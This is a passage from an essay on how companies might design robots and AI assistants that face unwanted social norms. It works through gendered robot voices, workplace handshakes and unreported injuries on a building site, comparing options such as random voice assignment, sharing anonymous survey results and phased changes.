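Letting users choose is also unsuitable when one person's choice burdens someone else. A man who hates taking orders from women would give the office robot a masculine voice, and the company would then be helping him keep a habit that the staff have agreed to drop. Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* notes that manufacturers also face financial pressure to exploit gender stereotypes. A company that offers a choice can still list the most popular stereotype first.

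### Random voices

A company with many robots could assign their voices at random. Suppose ten robots give instructions and ten take messages. If the company follows the staff's suggestions, nine of the robots that give instructions sound masculine, but only one of those that take messages does. Staff then mostly hear masculine voices giving orders and feminine voices taking messages. If the company instead randomly picks five robots in each group to have masculine voices and gives the rest feminine ones, staff can't infer a robot's job from its voice.

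This doesn't require anyone to find a neutral voice. It also makes it harder for a man who dislikes a feminine voice to claim that the company chose it to teach him a lesson. But he will hear feminine voices from five of the robots that give instructions, rather than one, so some tension is likely. A company with a single robot could switch between two voices once a month, which would give people time to get used to each.

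Choosing robots' voices at random also spreads the blame for mistakes. According to Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices*, one harm UNESCO named is that female assistants make women the "face" of errors in systems designed mostly by men. If every robot that gives instructions had a feminine voice and the software was unreliable, the staff might trust women's instructions even less. With random voices, half the mistakes would come from robots that sound like men.

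Random assignment would be a bad way to decide whether a robot should offer a handshake. People greet each other smoothly because they know what to expect, and a robot that offered its hand on some mornings but not others would make greetings awkward.

### Following the norm but adding a comment

The robot could shake a visitor's hand and mention that most of the staff would rather drop the custom. The visitor would get the greeting he expected, and the staff in York would learn that their colleagues dislike it too.

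There is some indirect evidence that such a comment could help, since Pepper's reply to the order to steal a cash box affected how people judged the theft. But Pepper's words matched its behaviour, whereas a robot that criticises handshakes while shaking hands might seem to be mocking the visitor. People may also notice what it does more than what it says.

A comment would probably do even less to offset the masculine voice. Some of Weßel and colleagues' interviewees thought users would stop assigning a gender to a robot once someone explained how it worked. The researchers think these interviewees underestimate how strongly people respond to robots as social beings. By the same reasoning, a robot with a commanding male voice would still evoke the stereotype even if it said that women lead just as well.

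If the company does want a comment, a small sign beside the robot is better than a remark that people hear ten times a day. The comment also has to be true, so the company has to ask the staff first.

### Telling people what their colleagues want

Once the company knows that only a fifth of the York staff think people ought to shake hands, it can tell the staff. No robot has to break the norm, and the staff decide for themselves what to do. The experiment with Saudi husbands shows that sharing this kind of information can change how people behave.

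The same announcement would achieve little in Hull, because the staff there already know that their colleagues want to stop. They just don't know when the others will do it. The poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment probably helped by giving people reason to expect a switch. The company could apply the same idea in Hull by asking everyone privately whether they would stop on the first of March if at least half of the office promised to do the same.

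If 70 people out of 100 say yes, the company announces the number, and all 70 know they won't be alone. If only 40 say yes, nobody has to do anything, and nobody learns who was willing. This removes much of the fear of going first but not the habit, so people will still put out their hands on the second of March, though they can treat it as a harmless slip.

In Leeds, where most people favour the handshake, publishing the results would probably strengthen the norm, because the few who dislike it would find out how few they are. That isn't a reason to hide the results, since most people there want the norm.

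### Changing the robots in agreed steps

An office that has agreed to drop handshakes could have its robots stop a few at a time. In the threshold example, with 100 people, 20 robots and a threshold of 30%, the number of staff who must go first falls by one for every robot that stops, provided that people give a robot the same weight as a colleague:

| Robots that have stopped | People who must go first |
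|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 16 |

With no robots in the office, the number would be 30. So if the company changes five robots and then abandons the plan, its robots as a whole still make the handshake slightly harder to end than if it had bought none. They make it easier to end only when the share of robots that have stopped shaking hands is higher than the staff's own threshold, which here means at least seven robots.

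Small steps give people time to get used to the change, and they let the company discover problems before they affect everyone. The staff should decide beforehand what would stop the plan, for example complaints from more than ten people in a month. Otherwise, one loud complaint in the first week might end it.

The steps shouldn't be so slow that people can't tell what the robots will do. Changing all the robots on one floor is better than changing one robot in each corridor, because visitors to that floor will know what to expect.

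### Review dates and constant updates

A company can also set a date on which it must reconsider the robot's behaviour, so that it doesn't have to wait for public criticism. Siri's history suggests why this might be useful. According to Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*, Apple replaced Siri's playful answer to a sexual insult with "I don't know how to respond to that" after the news site Quartz investigated such answers in 2017. Apple changed the default voice in 2021, two years after UNESCO's criticism, and an article in The Conversation suggests this could have been a response to the backlash.

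The review needs a rule for what happens if nobody makes a decision. If the old setting continues, a busy company can keep it forever by postponing the meeting. If the setting lapses, people who want to keep it have to ask for it. For the robot that gives instructions, the company could use the voice chosen by the staff for a year, then switch to random voices unless the staff give a reason to keep it.

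The review can still fail if the company asks the same question as before, because staff who thought a masculine voice sounded right last year will probably think so again.

Continuous updating avoids the wait for a review, and in the lock-in model, assistants that learn faster hold their users back less. But in York and Hull, a robot that learns from conduct would still shake hands even if it updated every night. To do better, it would have to learn from what people say they want, so somebody would have to keep asking them.

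The robot would also have to account for its own influence. Suppose it offers its hand to 100 people and 95 of them take it, mostly to be polite. If it counts those greetings as evidence, it will overestimate how popular the custom is. It should learn only from greetings between people, though the presence of robots may change those too.

### The remedies that Coggins and Steinert propose

Coggins and Steinert suggest that engineers could address the problems they describe by keeping a robot's catalogue of norms up to date, involving users in its design, and making sure that marginalised groups take part. They also recommend that engineers read social science and political theory. That advice is sensible but too general to settle which voice a designer should choose.

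An up-to-date catalogue of norms is useful when people have already begun to change. If an office has given up ties, for example, the robot should stop expecting them. The catalogue doesn't help much with a habit that people want to drop but still follow.

Involving users might help, but only if someone asks them to look critically at their own habits. In *Socially Assistive Robots as Decision Makers in the Wild*, Ahmed, Cosio and colleagues (2023) held five design workshops in which 30 people imagined a robot companion for trips into nature. The participants thought hard about safety. One of their robots warns its user not to walk on a frozen lake, lets him ignore the warning, and pulls him out when he falls in. Another suggests taking pictures for social media. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that such robots should imitate human behaviour and social norms.

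The workshops weren't about unwanted norms, so understandably none came up. But the robot that suggests pictures shows how easily a habit can become part of a design. Some people walking in the woods might prefer a robot that doesn't remind them to post about the walk.

The company whose robot gives instructions could instead use its workshop to ask 20 members of staff which voice suits such a robot, and another 20 which voice suits a robot that takes messages, without telling either group about the other. If 16 of the first group choose a masculine voice and only 6 of the second do, the organisers can show all the staff the difference before they make a recommendation, and ask whether they are happy with it. Since the staff already favour equal treatment, many of them may change their minds.

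Including marginalised groups is the most useful of the three remedies for this kind of habit. Coggins and Steinert recommend it mainly to protect against the tyranny of the majority, but it also helps people notice what they are doing. A woman whose instructions have been questioned all year already knows the pattern without attending a workshop. She shouldn't have to be the only one to point it out, so it is better to invite several women in positions of authority and collect some of their comments anonymously.

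### Comparing the options

Only one design in this table, telling people what their colleagues want, is supported by a field experiment. The other entries are judgments based on the evidence about people and machines described so far.

| Design | Effect on the norm | Social tension | Respect for users' choice | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | May strengthen it | Low | Follows habits, which may differ from wishes | What people do |
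| Deviate | May weaken it | Often high | Low, unless people have agreed | What people want and how they will react |
| Abstain | Little or none | Low if people see that the norm doesn't apply | High | Whether people apply the norm anyway |
| Let each user choose | Small, and may repeat stereotypes | Low | High for the user, low for others affected | Each user's preference |
| Assign at random | Breaks the link between a role and a stereotype | Moderate | Low | Which features carry the stereotype |
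| Comply with a comment | Uncertain | Low to moderate | Moderate | What people privately think |
| Tell the group what its members want | Strong if people misjudge each other | Low to moderate | High | Honest anonymous answers |
| Deviate in agreed steps | Grows with each step | Moderate | High for those who agreed | A clear agreement and a count of complaints |
| Set a review date | None before the date | Low | High if users take part | A new survey at each review |
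| Update continuously | Follows a change that has begun | Low | Depends on what the machine learns from | A constant supply of data |

A designer can combine several of these options. For instance, they could assign voices at random and set a review date, or tell people what their colleagues want as a first step towards an agreement. To choose among the options, the designer can ask four questions about any norm. Do most people want it gone, and do they know this about each other? Can the machine avoid taking part in it? Who suffers from the norm, and who would suffer if the machine broke it? What have these people agreed to?

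### The voice of the robot that gives instructions

The staff say they reject unequal treatment, and they know their colleagues say the same. The robot probably can't stay neutral as long as it speaks, because people may hear any voice that gives orders as male. The women in charge suffer from the norm, but they may also be blamed for a robot that challenges it, and nobody has agreed to such a challenge yet.

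The company should therefore first ask the women in charge what they would prefer. If they don't object, it should give half of its robots masculine voices and the other half feminine ones, tell the staff why, and set a date to review the result, when it can compare how often people questioned each kind of voice. It should leave out the more provocative reminders about respect, at least at first.

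If the women expect to be blamed whatever the company tells the staff, the robot should show its instructions on a screen. If listeners can't tell whether a voice is male or female even when it gives orders, the company can use that voice instead of randomising.

If an anonymous survey reveals that most of the staff do want men to lead, the company can no longer claim to be helping the staff do what they want. It still has a good reason to divide the voices equally, because the norm harms the women. But it should expect more complaints and do more to protect the women from them.

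### The handshake

In the handshake case, the company can buy a robot without arms that greets visitors with a friendly sentence. This is right for York, Hull and the divided office, and it would do no great harm in Leeds. The robot won't end the custom, but the staff can end it themselves if the company tells people in York what their colleagues think and asks people in Hull to set a date for stopping. In the divided office, those who value the handshake can keep shaking hands with each other.

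If the robot needs arms for its work, the company has to know which office the robot is in. In Leeds, it should offer its hand, because most people there want the custom. In York, it should shake hands when someone else offers but not offer first, and it can stop altogether once the staff have seen the survey and agreed to the change. In Hull, it can stop on the date the staff have chosen. In the divided office, it should keep accepting handshakes, since a refusal would insult the minority and the majority can avoid the handshake by not offering a hand.

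If a dangerous infection broke out, the robot should immediately stop shaking hands in all four offices, even Leeds, and explain why. The custom would then be a danger to people's health instead of only a nuisance, and nobody should have to wait for a vote to avoid that danger.

### Injuries that nobody reports

Suppose workers on a building site don't report injuries, because anyone who does looks weak and makes his crew look careless. Some have lost the use of a hand after going without treatment. The company introduces an AI assistant that talks to each worker at the end of a shift and writes the daily report. It has learnt from past reports to leave injuries out.

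Most of the designs that suit the handshake fail when the norm is to keep quiet about injuries. An assistant that abstains by never mentioning injuries produces the same reports as one that follows the norm. If the company randomly chose half the workers to ask about injuries, the other half would get no help. Scheduling a review of the norm for next year would not help a worker who is injured today.

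Even agreed steps would do harm. Imagine four crews with three serious unreported injuries a year each. If the company introduces the new assistant to one crew immediately and adds another every three months, the other crews wait three, six and nine months. Together that is 18 months without the assistant, during which they can expect

18 × 3/12 = 4.5

more serious injuries that nobody reports.

The assistant should therefore break the norm from the first day by asking every worker, in private, whether he got hurt. Because it asks everyone the same question, nobody looks weak for having the conversation. If a worker says yes, it should help him get treatment and explain who will see the report. Much of the annoyance will then fall on the company and its software instead of the injured man.

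Whether the norm is unwanted makes little difference in this case. If 80% of the workers thought that real men don't report injuries, the other 20% would still need a doctor, and so would many of the 80%. The company could use the majority's opinion to estimate resistance, but that opinion wouldn't give the majority a right to leave injured people without help.

If the injuries were only bruises and blisters, the company could take its time and let the crews agree on how the assistant should ask. If foremen punished men who reported injuries, a worker could lose his job over a report with his name on it. In that case, the assistant should put injured workers in touch with a doctor and give the company only anonymous totals until the company can stop the foremen from punishing anyone.
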